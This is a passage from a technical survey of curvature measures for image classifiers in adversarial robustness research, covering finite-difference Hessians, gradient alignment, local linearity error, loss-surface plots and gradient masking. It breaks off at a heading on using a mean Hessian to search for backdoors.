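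The estimate therefore depends on both the point and the step $h$. In the same example it is 9.1 at $h = 0.11$ and 0.2 at $h = 5$, because the gradient jumps once, by 1, and the formula divides this jump by $h$. A fair comparison of two networks requires the same $h$ for both, and a curvature value for a ReLU network means little unless the paper states $h$.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue for a finite $h$ because they want to measure how the gradient varies across the neighbourhood that an attack can reach, and a vanishing step might capture only very local variations that don't matter. Results in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) give some support to this view. For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem implies that a linear approximation predicts the loss better over a shorter step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that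 the same holds in practice for ReLU networks, although these networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Matching $h$ to the attack requires attention to units. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks for low curvature using $h = 1.5$ and a direction vector of length 1, and they state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, the step changes each colour value by 0.027, about a 300th of the budget of 8 in their tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same $h$ would change each colour value by 6.9/255, close to the full budget. Taken literally, the published setting therefore measures curvature much closer to the image than the attack scale that motivated the choice. The length of a random direction vector also affects the step size. A Gaussian vector in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55, so with the same $h$ it moves the image about 55 times as far as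 a vector of length 1.

A large $h$ also weakens the mathematical basis for power iteration and Lanczos, which require multiplication by a fixed symmetric matrix. When the step crosses kinks, doubling $v$ no longer doubles the gradient's change, and the measured changes may not correspond to any single matrix. The result is still a useful summary of bending at that scale, but it isn't strictly an eigenvalue. It's sensible to repeat the measurement with $h$ halved and doubled to check that the ranking of the networks stays the same.

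### Why the loss curves even when the logits don't

Cross-entropy adds curvature of its own, because it turns the logits into probabilities and takes a logarithm. Let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities, $J$ the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits, and $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The chain rule then splits the input Hessian into two parts:

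$$H = J^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k.$$

The first part comes from the loss function and depends only on the slopes of the logits and the predicted probabilities. The second part contains the curvature of the network, which is zero away from the kinks in a ReLU network. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* similarly splits the Hessian of the squared loss into two terms, the gradient multiplied by itself and the prediction error multiplied by the model's curvature.

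With two classes, the first part gives the loss a curvature of $p(1-p)a^2$ along the gradient, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $a$ is the slope of the difference between the two logits. With $a = 10$, this is 9 when $p$ is 0.9 and only 0.1 when $p$ is 0.999, even though the logits have the same curvature in both cases.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, study explanations that use input gradients to show which pixels influenced a prediction. They take the gradient of the log-probability instead of the logit, which makes second derivatives non-zero even in ReLU networks, so they see no need to replace the activation function before measuring curvature. But these second derivatives still leave out the kinks. Automatic differentiation can therefore give a plausible, non-zero Hessian for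 a ReLU network that measures only the loss function's share of the curvature. For a two-class network, the normalised curvature computed this way is exactly $pa$, the slope of the logits multiplied by the confidence, so it carries no information about how the network bends.

A common smooth replacement for ReLU is softplus, $\log(1+e^{\beta x})/\beta$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Qin and colleagues trained their networks with $\beta = 1$. Srinivas and colleagues used $\beta = 1000$ for their standard network, to imitate ReLU while keeping the second derivative well defined. But a softplus this sharp has its curvature concentrated almost as narrowly around zero as ReLU's. Its second derivative is 197 at $x = -0.001$ and practically zero at $x = -0.1$, so the Hessian at an image depends heavily on which units have inputs very close to zero.

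Swapping the activation after training is riskier because it produces a different network. When Mehrpanah and colleagues did this to a ResNet-50 classifier for Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Its gradients became extremely stable only because the network no longer worked.

### Curvature along the gradient

An attacker's first step usually follows the gradient, so it makes sense to measure curvature in that direction. One measure is $g^{\top}Hg/\|g\|^2$, the second derivative of the loss along the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a version suited to attacks in the maximum norm. They took the sign of each gradient entry, scaled the vector to length 1 to get $z$, and computed $\|Hz\|$, the size of the gradient's change per unit of distance along $z$. This takes two gradient computations, one at the image and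 one a step $h$ away, which is much less computation than finding the top eigenvalue.

The most curved direction may differ from the gradient, and the overlaps of 0.43 and 0.90 show how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose that adversarial fine-tuning lowers the top eigenvalue from 100 to 10 and that the other eigenvalues are negligible. The second derivative along the gradient is the top eigenvalue times the squared overlap, so it falls only from about 18 to 8, a little more than twofold instead of tenfold. With $\|Hz\|$, taking $z$ along the gradient itself, the drop is from 43 to 9, which is closer but still less than fivefold. Both measures understate the curvature of the ordinary network more, because its gradient is less well aligned with its most curved direction.

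The shortcut seems to work better within one training run. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network to lower $\|Hz\|$, their estimate of the Frobenius norm, averaged over 1,000 images, also fell. This suggests the training hadn't simply shifted the curvature to other directions.

### Normalised curvature

Srinivas and colleagues object that a Hessian norm mixes two properties. Robust networks tend to have small gradients, and a function with small gradients tends to have a small Hessian even if its shape is no straighter. They divide one by the other:

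$$C(x) = \frac{\|H\|_2}{\|g\|_2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\|H\|_2$ is the spectral norm (the largest absolute eigenvalue) and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, at the price of making $C$ depend very slightly on the scale of the loss.

If the loss is locally quadratic, moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most about $rC(x)$ times its original length, where $C(x)$ is the normalised curvature. The gradient can therefore change completely over a distance of roughly $1/C(x)$. This distance is about 0.004 for the standard CIFAR-100 network, whose average normalised curvature is 271, and 0.04 for the network trained with both a curvature and a slope penalty, whose average is 25. The attacks in the same paper had Euclidean budgets of 0.05 to 0.2. If the budgets and curvature values use the same pixel scale, the gradient can change considerably within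 these budgets even for the network with lower curvature.

Srinivas and colleagues also state that the local linearity error, divided by the length of the gradient, is at most $\tfrac12 r^2$ times the largest normalised curvature anywhere. This bound can fail for larger moves. The function $e^x$ has a normalised curvature of 1 everywhere (leaving out $\epsilon$), so for a move of 1 from $x = 0$ the bound is 0.5, but the relative error is $e - 2$, or about 0.72. It fails because the gradient grows along the way, while the error is divided by the gradient at the start. Their later bound on how far the loss can change includes an exponential factor for this growth.

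When the network classifies an image very confidently, the gradient is close to zero. Normalised curvature can then be large even though neither the slope nor the bend would help an attacker much. Once the gradient is shorter than $\epsilon$, the result also depends on the choice of that constant. It is therefore best to report normalised curvature together with the slope.

### Measures that cover the whole budget

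The local linearity error of Qin and colleagues also captures curvature farther from $x$, which the Hessian at $x$ does not. For the earlier linear classifier with a logit scale of 10, the Hessian at $x$ gives an estimate of 0.002 for the gap between the loss and its linear approximation at the decision boundary, but the actual gap is 0.69.

Qin and colleagues compute the error with 50 steps of PGD. The attack looks for the $\delta$ that maximises the gap instead of the loss. The slope of the gap with respect to $\delta$ is, up to its sign, $\nabla\ell(x+\delta) - \nabla\ell(x)$, so each step costs one ordinary gradient and needs no second derivatives. The search has to start from a random point, because at $\delta = 0$ this slope is zero. The result, $\gamma(\varepsilon, x)$, limits how far the loss can change for every $\delta$ within the budget:

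$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

This bound is exact for the true maximum, but the search may miss the largest gap. So a computed $\gamma$ is an underestimate, like every attack result, and doesn't certify anything.

The local linearity error depends on the attacker's norm, unlike the eigenvalues. Suppose the loss is quadratic with the example matrix as its Hessian. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the largest gap is $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 4.62$, or 0.023. With a budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm, the attacker can move both inputs by 0.1, and the gap is 0.045. In 3,072 dimensions the difference can be far larger. However, multiplying the loss by 10 also multiplies $\gamma$ by 10. You also can't tell from a single large value whether the surface bends gently over the whole distance or sharply at one place.

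Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a cheaper check, called gradient alignment. It compares the direction of the gradient at the image with its direction at a random point within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\, \nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where every entry of $\eta$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. They also average this over the data. The value is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Each random point costs one extra gradient, and multiplying the loss by a constant changes nothing.

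Gradient alignment proved useful for detecting a sudden failure of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step FGSM attacks with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment on the test images dropped sharply at the same time, so computing two gradients per image was enough to detect that the one-step attack was no longer reliable.

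High alignment is weaker evidence of low curvature, since the cosine ignores the gradient's length. In a linear two-class classifier, the gradient of the loss always points the same way, so the alignment is exactly 1 even where the loss is strongly curved. Random points can also miss a narrow region where the gradient changes direction. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a worst-case version, which searches for the nearby point where the gradient's direction changes most, while penalizing changes in the predicted log-probabilities. This takes more computation but doesn't depend on a random point landing in the right region.

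### The local Lipschitz constant

The local Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere within the budget, so it measures slope, not curvature. It appears in the same discussions because bending is one way for the slope to become large away from the image. For a differentiable function $f$ it is

$$L(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_q,$$

where the norm of the gradient has to match the norm of the attack. Euclidean attacks call for the Euclidean norm. Attacks in the maximum norm call for the sum of the absolute gradient entries, because the attacker can change every pixel at once.

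A global constant, which holds for all inputs, is usually too pessimistic for this purpose. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the standard bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the actual gradients near an input may be much smaller. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) states that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard and cites evidence that the local constant indicates robustness better.

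There are two practical ways to estimate the local constant. CLEVER, described in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, samples points around the input, computes the gradient at each and estimates the largest gradient norm using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses a search similar to PGD. Both methods can miss the steepest point, so dividing the margin by either estimate gives only an estimate of the safe distance, without a guarantee.

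A steep but straight function has a high local Lipschitz constant and no curvature. Comparing the constant with the slope at the image helps distinguish steepness from curvature. If the slope is 1 at the image and 10 somewhere within the budget, the function must bend in between, but if the slope is 10 at both points, the function may be straight.

### The curvature rate

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, proposed a measure that uses derivatives beyond the second. It describes how quickly the size of the derivatives grows from one order to the next:

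$$\lambda = \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac1n \log\|D^n f\|,$$

where $D^n f$ is the $n$-th derivative with respect to the input. In practice, Poschl computes derivatives up to about the fourth, plots the logarithm of their size against $n$ and takes the slope of the best-fitting line. For $\sin 3x$, the derivatives reach sizes of 3, 9, 27 and 81, so $\lambda$ is $\log 3$, or 1.10. Multiplying the function by a constant shifts all the logarithms equally and leaves the slope unchanged.

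Poschl tested the measure on two simple datasets, MNIST and Two Moons. In Two Moons, a classifier separates two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The estimates there barely changed with the number of random directions or the choice of test points near the boundary. They rose with the number of derivative orders in the fit, from 1.39 with three to 1.63 with four and 1.82 with five, whereas truly exponential growth would have given the same value each time.

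The paper's theory also has gaps. Poschl writes that $\lambda = -\log R$ for a function whose power series converges up to a distance $R$. For $1/(1-x)$, $R$ is 1, so the formula gives 0, but the paper also states that $\lambda$ is infinite for this function. Infinity is correct under the paper's definition, because the $n$-th derivative at zero is $n!$, which grows faster than any exponential. The formula would be right if the definition first divided each derivative by $n!$, but it doesn't.

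Networks with good accuracy had $\lambda$ values of about 1.5 to 2.0 on Two Moons and about −3 on MNIST, which Poschl interprets as an intrinsic curvature scale of each task. Input units alone could produce a difference of that size. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 lowers $\lambda$ by $\log 255$, or 5.5, without any change to the network. It is also unclear how $\lambda$ relates to test error. The two had no significant correlation among 40 networks trained on clean Two Moons data. In a pooled analysis that included noisy labels, Poschl says that error rises with $\lambda$ but reports a regression coefficient of −0.285, which means that error falls.

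Poschl ran no adversarial attacks and leaves robustness to future work. For now there is no evidence that the curvature rate predicts it.

### Which measure suits which question

The top eigenvalue, together with the slope and the margin, is the right choice for estimating the smallest harmful change in the Euclidean norm, because these are the quantities in the theorem. Reporting normalised curvature and slope together shows whether a training method makes a network straighter or merely less steep. The local linearity error is the best choice for checking whether the surface is straight across the attacker's whole budget, and for detecting gradient masking. Gradient alignment is a substitute that needs little compute, which makes it useful during training, when even 50 gradients per image are too many.

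The Frobenius norm suits questions about overall bending, and curvature along the gradient is good enough for following a single network over time. The trace is hard to recommend for input curvature because its positive and negative terms can cancel. They can't cancel when automatic differentiation is used on a ReLU network, since the only curvature it measures comes from the loss function and is never negative, but the resulting Hessian leaves out the network's kinks.

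Interpreting a value of any curvature measure requires knowing the pixel scale and the activation function. For finite differences, it also requires knowing the step $h$ and the length of the direction vector. The pixel-scale column in the table below assumes that the budget and $h$ are rescaled along with the pixels.

| Measure | Formula | Typical cost at one input | Loss multiplied by $k$ | Pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 | Main blind spot |
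|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ | About 2 backward passes per step, 10 to 50 steps | Multiplied by $k$ | Divided by 65,025 | All other directions |
| Trace | $\sum_i\lambda_i$ | About 2 backward passes per random vector | Multiplied by $k$ | Divided by 65,025 | Upward and downward bends cancel |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$ | About 2 backward passes per random vector, often 100 vectors | Multiplied by $k$ | Divided by 65,025 | One sharp bend looks like many slight ones |
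| Curvature along the gradient | $g^{\top}Hg/\lVert g\rVert^2$ or $\lVert Hz\rVert$ | 2 gradients | Multiplied by $k$ | Divided by 65,025 | Sharper bends in other directions |
| Normalised curvature | $\lVert H\rVert_2/(\lVert g\rVert_2+\epsilon)$ | As for the top eigenvalue | Almost unchanged | Divided by about 255 | Unstable where the gradient is near zero |
| Local linearity error | $\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$ | About 50 gradients | Multiplied by $k$ | Unchanged | The search may miss the largest gap |
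| Gradient alignment | Mean cosine between gradients | 1 gradient, plus 1 per random point | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes in the gradient's length |
| Local Lipschitz constant | Largest gradient norm within the budget | 1 gradient per sampled point | Multiplied by $k$ | Divided by 255 | Steep and bent look alike |
| Curvature rate | Slope of $\log\lVert D^nf\rVert$ against $n$ | Derivatives up to about the fourth order | Unchanged | Lowered by 5.5 | Depends on the highest order; no test against attacks |

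## Drawing the loss surface around one input

Two images can have the same top eigenvalue even though the loss climbs steadily around one and dips before climbing around the other. To see these differences, researchers draw the loss surface around each image. A drawing can show only two of the image's thousands of dimensions, so its appearance depends heavily on which two they choose.

### The plotting procedure

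With the weights and the correct label fixed, the drawing starts from an image $x$ and two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$. It shows the loss

$$V(i, j) = \ell(x + i\,d_1 + j\,d_2)$$

for a grid of values of $i$ and $j$.

1. Pick an image, usually one that the network classifies correctly.
2. Pick the two directions, make them perpendicular and fix their lengths.
3. Compute the loss at every point on the grid.
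4. Draw the values as a surface or a contour map, with the same axes and the same loss scale for every network in the comparison.

Once the directions are fixed, computing the loss over the grid takes only forward passes. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* uses a 50-by-50 grid, which takes 2,500 forward passes. Its axes run from 0 to 8/255 along the gradient and along a random direction, so the plot covers only one quadrant of the slice.

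The lengths of the two direction vectors determine how much a step along each axis changes the input. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the sign of the gradient and the sign of random noise. Almost every entry of both vectors is +1 or −1, so a step of ε along either axis changes every colour value by ε. Steps along both axes add together, so the point at 8/255 on both axes changes about half of the colour values by 16/255 and leaves the rest as they were. Only the diamond where $|i| + |j| \le \varepsilon$ is within the attacker's limit, so the attacker cannot reach a peak in a corner of the square.

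If both directions have a Euclidean length of 1 instead, $i$ and $j$ are Euclidean distances. A CIFAR-10 plot that extends 8/255 along each axis then covers only 0.03, whereas an attacker who changes every colour value by 8/255 moves the image by 1.74. Two plots with the same axis labels can therefore differ in scale by a factor of 55.

How smooth the surface looks also depends on which loss is plotted. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) plots the surface for three networks, using both cross-entropy and a loss designed for attacks. The attack loss looked smoother for all three, most clearly for the network trained on one-step FGSM attacks.

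### What each direction shows

The gradient is the natural axis for studying one-step attacks. A plot along it shows how steeply the loss starts to rise and whether it keeps rising, both of which FGSM relies on.

An axis can also point from the image to an adversarial example that a stronger attack has found, so that the slice contains at least one known failure. The slice doesn't contain the attack's path, because PGD changes direction along the way and the axis is a straight line to the endpoint.

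The boundary normal is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point nearest the input. The distance along this axis at which the label changes is the adversarial distance, and the second axis shows whether the boundary curves nearby. In practice, researchers have to approximate the nearest point using the smallest adversarial change that an attack finds.

A random direction shows the effect of noise. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared it with three attack directions, each computed from a different attack objective, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The decision boundary was far from the image along the random direction, but could be less than 1/255 away in the maximum norm along the attack directions. This fits the common observation that small random noise rarely changes the predicted label.

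### Why a random slice misses sharp bends

Suppose that the input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 100 and that the other 3,071 are zero. The curvature along a direction $v$ of length 1 is 100 times the squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and the top eigenvector. For any $v$, the squared cosines with all 3,072 eigenvectors add up to 1. If $v$ is random they all have the same average, which must be 1/3072. The expected curvature is therefore

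$$\mathbb{E}[v^{\top}Hv] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{d} = \frac{100}{3072} \approx 0.03.$$

Adding a second random direction barely helps to reveal the sharp bend. The largest curvature in any direction within the slice averages 0.065, and only about one random slice in five million contains a direction with a curvature of 1 or more. Over a distance of 0.1, the curvature adds 0.5 to the loss along the top eigenvector but only about 0.00016 along a typical random direction. A random slice would look much the same on a surface with no sharp bend, where all 3,072 eigenvalues were 0.03.

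Experiments also suggest that a few directions matter far more than the rest. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), the inputs have 784 dimensions, as MNIST digits do. Removing the part of an adversarial change that lay in a chosen seven-dimensional subspace eliminated about two thirds of the change's effect, while doing the same with a random seven-dimensional subspace eliminated almost none.

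Using the gradient as one of the axes reduces the problem without solving it, because the gradient only partly overlaps with the top eigenvector.

### Blank regions and the logit margin

Cross-entropy plots often have large blank areas where the network is confident. Yu and colleagues explain this with a ten-class example in which all nine wrong classes have a logit of 1. The loss is 2.30 if the correct class also has a logit of 1, 0.15 if its logit leads the others by 4, 0.06 at a lead of 5, and 0.003 at a lead of 8. An attacker could therefore halve a lead of 8 while raising the loss by only 0.15, which is hard to see on a vertical scale that runs up to 3.

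Yu and colleagues plot the logit margin instead, the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x).$$

The margin is positive where the network is right and negative where it is wrong, so the contour line at zero is the decision boundary. The margin also keeps changing where cross-entropy has flattened out.

The slope of a margin surface is a poor basis for comparing networks because it depends on the scale of the logits. The distance from the image to the zero contour is safer to compare, since rescaling the logits doesn't change it. A margin surface can have creases where the highest-scoring wrong class changes, even if every logit is linear.

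### Two ResNets with different robustness

Yu and colleagues used these plots to test whether flatness in weight space indicates robustness. They compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same ResNet architecture, one trained normally and the other with PGD-based adversarial training. Both classified about 90% of clean images correctly. Under attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the normally trained model and 44.71% for the adversarially trained one.

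The ordinary and adversarially trained networks' losses both had a wide, flat valley when plotted over the weights, and Yu and colleagues saw no obvious difference between them. When the loss was plotted over the input instead, the ordinary network had a deep, narrow valley around the image, while the adversarially trained network's valley was much wider and flatter.

One such pair is enough to refute the idea that a flat-looking weight-space plot guarantees robustness. The paper's broader claim, that the input-space surface correlates well with robustness, would need evidence from many networks and images. Yu and colleagues also judged the surfaces by eye.

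Yu and colleagues did compute averages for another pair of networks, two MNIST classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had released. Under adversarial perturbations of up to 0.3, the adversarially trained classifier kept about 88% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell to 0.0%. Yu's group drew 100 random test images and computed the gradient and Hessian of the logit margin at each.

| Average over 100 MNIST images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
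|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient | about 500 | about 50 |
| $\ell_1$ norm of the Hessian | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| Gradient entries near zero | 1.1% | 54.0% |
| Hessian eigenvalues near zero | 65.6% | 97.1% |

The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values, and multiplying the gradient's norm by the budget gives the most the slope can change the margin. The gradient norm differed tenfold between the networks, but the Hessian norm only by a factor of 2.4. If the Hessian norm is also a sum over entries, curvature at the image could change the ordinary network's margin by at most 0.06 within the budget, compared with 150 for the slope. On these figures, the networks differ mainly in steepness.

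The Hessian values are also hard to interpret. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, a 2019 follow-up by Yu, Qin and colleagues, describes the network up to its logits as piecewise linear. For such a network, a non-zero Hessian of the margin depends on how it is computed, and the 2018 paper doesn't give its method or a step size. The 100-image check also left out the two ResNets, so no averages support their plots.

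### Pictures as evidence about gradient masking

Researchers often use these pictures to argue about gradient masking, but the pictures are much better at exposing masking than at ruling it out. If the surface around one image has many false peaks and dips, gradient attacks may well fail there for reasons unrelated to robustness. A smooth surface around one image is only weak evidence that the surface is smooth around other images, or in other slices through the same image.

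*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses a picture in the first way. One axis points towards an adversarial example, and the other is a random direction perpendicular to it. The loss surface of the full defence was extremely spiky, with many local minima. The surface of a modified version was much smoother but still had a significant local minimum. The paper concludes that simple gradient descent on the full defence is very unlikely to find adversarial examples. This is a sound use of a picture because the axis towards the adversarial example shows that a failure exists, and the spikes show why an ordinary attack would miss it.

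*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* draws the opposite conclusion from similar plots. It trains a network with a one-step attack and plots the loss around a single test image, along the gradient and a perpendicular direction. The surface is smooth, like that of a PGD-trained network, while that of an FGSM-trained network is convoluted. The paper presents this as verifying that its defence doesn't mask gradients. The comparison makes severe masking at that image less likely, but one image is not enough to verify the general claim.

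In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) offer even weaker evidence that their defence doesn't mask gradients. DRIFT passes images through a randomised set of trained filters before they reach a classifier. Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss on a 41-by-41 grid, extending 3/255 each way along two random perpendicular unit vectors, and it changed by only 0.00004 to 0.00005.

If the axes are Euclidean distances, as directions of length 1 imply, the farthest corner of the square is 0.017 from the image. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255, the budget in their maximum-norm attacks, moves the image by 6.1, more than 350 times as far. The small change in the loss also doesn't mean that the gradient is small. In so many dimensions, a gradient of length 1 would typically change the loss by only about 0.00005 between the centre and a corner of the square. Moving the image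 a distance of 1 along that gradient, which their Euclidean attacks allow, would raise the loss by 1 if the loss were linear. An image can therefore be easy to attack even though its plot is flat.

Guesmi and Shafique also tested DRIFT with attacks that don't use gradients, which is a more direct check. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) describes one such attack, SPSA. It moves the image slightly forwards and backwards along random directions whose entries are +1 or −1, and uses the differences in the loss to estimate which way to move it. If such an attack succeeds where PGD fails, PGD probably failed because its gradients were unreliable. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes replacing the yes-or-no judgement with metrics for the degree of masking, which would allow comparisons between networks.

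### Pictures as evidence of robustness

Other papers infer robustness from a flat surface. Liu et al. (2025), in *AdaGAT*, plot the loss along a 20-step PGD direction and a random one. Their figure has three panels, one for a baseline and two for their own method with different random directions. They call their surface "visibly flatter" and take this as a sign of improved robustness. The second random direction is a useful check, but the baseline needs the same check, and a second direction doesn't show whether the surface looks similar around other images.

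The mismatch is larger when a paper supports a claim about changed inputs with a plot of the loss over weights, as *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* does. Its plot uses images already attacked with 20-step PGD, so it is more relevant to robustness than a plot using clean images. But the plot's flatness shows only how well the network tolerates changes to its weights.

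*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* handles the limits of its picture better. It shows a flatter loss surface for one image but acknowledges that a single sample gives only a limited view of the dataset. To support the picture, it also reports the top eigenvalue averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its training method generally lowered this average.

### Finding a shape worth measuring

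Plots of the loss surface are also useful before researchers know what to measure. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw in one-step training. They drew nine panels, one for each combination of three datasets and three kinds of training. One unit on the axes was a full FGSM step.

The loss surfaces of networks with ordinary training had no consistent shape. After catastrophic overfitting, the loss on all three datasets rose to a bump close to the image, then flattened out farther along the FGSM direction. An FGSM attack with the full budget would step over this bump, while PGD's smaller steps could land on it.

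Accuracy figures support this reading for CIFAR-10 images as a group. Teymourian and colleagues measured the accuracy of a network that had collapsed in this way under attacks of different sizes. Under FGSM, accuracy was 38.17% with a budget of 3/255, 91.33% with 5/255 and 58.07% with 9/255. If the loss had risen steadily along the FGSM direction, accuracy would not have been so much higher at the larger budgets. PGD reduced accuracy to below 0.2% at all three budgets.

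The bump led them to a measure called PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient where the attack starts and the gradient where it ends. For a small step of length $\alpha$ along a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where $(Hv)_{\perp g}$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to the gradient. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the measure costs almost nothing. In one run it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Like gradient alignment, it misses bending that changes only the gradient's length.

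Before the collapse, gradient alignment, which uses a random direction, was often higher than PertAlign. This is expected if random directions reflect average curvature and attack directions are more sharply curved. The gap disappeared during the collapse, which suggests that the loss had become strongly curved in almost every direction. A random slice could reveal such widespread curvature, though it would miss a single sharply curved direction.

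In a 2019 follow-up, Yu and colleagues went beyond pictures and defined a robustness score as 1 divided by the largest change in the network's predictions that gradient ascent finds within the budget. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, after dividing the logits by their largest absolute value so that the logit scale would not affect the score. For a small MNIST network of the LeNet type, the score was 94 without a defence, 265 with an older form of adversarial training and 958 with PGD-based training. Accuracy under 30-step PGD rose in the same order, from 2.8% to 51.8% to 92.3%. But the score depends on a search, so gradient masking could inflate it as it inflates robust accuracy.

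### Making the pictures representative

Researchers need to choose the images at random before looking at any surface, and use the same images for every network they compare. They can also reuse the same random directions, but the gradient and attack directions will differ between networks because each network has its own weak points.

All panels should share one vertical scale and one set of axes, with the norm of the directions stated and the attack budget marked. If each panel has its own scale, a loss that rises by 0.01 can look as steep as one that rises by 10. Extending the axes past the budget also helps. When Yu and colleagues plotted the adversarially trained MNIST network, the margin stayed on a plateau up to a change of about 0.3, the budget used in its training, so a plot that stopped there would have missed the plateau's edge.

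A grid of twenty small panels shows more than one large surface, and a statistic computed across the whole test set can help researchers choose the panels. For example, they could sort the test images by top eigenvalue and draw the surfaces at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Readers would then see a typical surface next to a sharply bent one and know how common each is.

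## Averaging curvature over many inputs

Researchers can summarize many input Hessians in one number by averaging the top eigenvalue at each image, or by averaging the Hessians first and then finding the top eigenvalue. The first number measures sensitivity to attacks fitted to each image, and the second measures sensitivity to one change added to every image. The first can be large even when the second is small.

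### Two averages for two kinds of attack

Let $H_i$ be the input Hessian at image $i$, for $n$ images. The two quantities are

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_{\max}(H_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H_i\Big).$$

Two images with two pixels each might have diagonal Hessians, with diagonal entries (10, 0) for the first image and (0, 10) for the second. The loss then curves only along the first pixel around the first image, and only along the second pixel around the second. Each Hessian has a top eigenvalue of 10, so the mean of the top eigenvalues is 10. The mean Hessian has diagonal entries (5, 5), so its top eigenvalue is 5.

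An attacker who can choose a different change for each image can move the first image along pixel 1 and the second along pixel 2, where the curvature is 10 in each case. If the attacker has to add the same change to both images, a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the pixel 1 axis has a curvature of $10\cos^2\theta$ at the first image and $10\sin^2\theta$ at the second, so the average is 5 at every angle.

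The mean of the top eigenvalues is never smaller than the top eigenvalue of the mean Hessian. Let $v$ be a unit top eigenvector of the mean Hessian. Its eigenvalue is the average of the curvatures $v^{\top}H_iv$, and no direction at image $i$ has a curvature above $\lambda_{\max}(H_i)$. The two quantities are equal only if $v$ is a top eigenvector at every image. They can differ greatly. If each of 100 images has curvature 10 in one direction and zero curvature in all directions perpendicular to it, and these 100 directions are mutually perpendicular, the mean of the top eigenvalues is 10 and the top eigenvalue of the mean Hessian is 0.1.

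Upward and downward curvature can also cancel in the mean Hessian. If the Hessians at two inputs are diag(10, −10) and diag(−10, 10), their mean is zero, although the surface bends sharply at both inputs.

The mean Hessian describes a shared change because of the quadratic formula. If the attacker adds the same $r$ to every image, the average loss becomes approximately

$$\bar\ell + \bar g^{\top}r + \tfrac12\, r^{\top}\bar H r,$$

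where the bars mark averages over the images. Slopes average in the same way as Hessians, so gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. A mean Hessian with small eigenvalues therefore doesn't rule out a harmful shared change, because the mean gradient may still be long.

The order of operations matters for some curvature measures but not others. The trace is a sum of diagonal entries, so it is 10 in the first example either way. The Frobenius norm is 10 if computed before averaging and 7.07 if computed after. A paper that reports an "average curvature" needs to state whether the measure was computed before or after averaging.

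Finding the top eigenvalue of the mean Hessian takes as much computation as finding the top eigenvalue at each image and averaging the results. To multiply the mean Hessian by a vector, a program multiplies each image's Hessian by that vector and averages the products. Ten steps of power iteration on 10,000 images therefore take 100,000 Hessian-vector products either way. But the separate calculation gives 10,000 eigenvalues, which researchers can sort and plot, while the mean Hessian gives only one top eigenvalue for the whole dataset.

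### A mean Hessian in the search for backdoors

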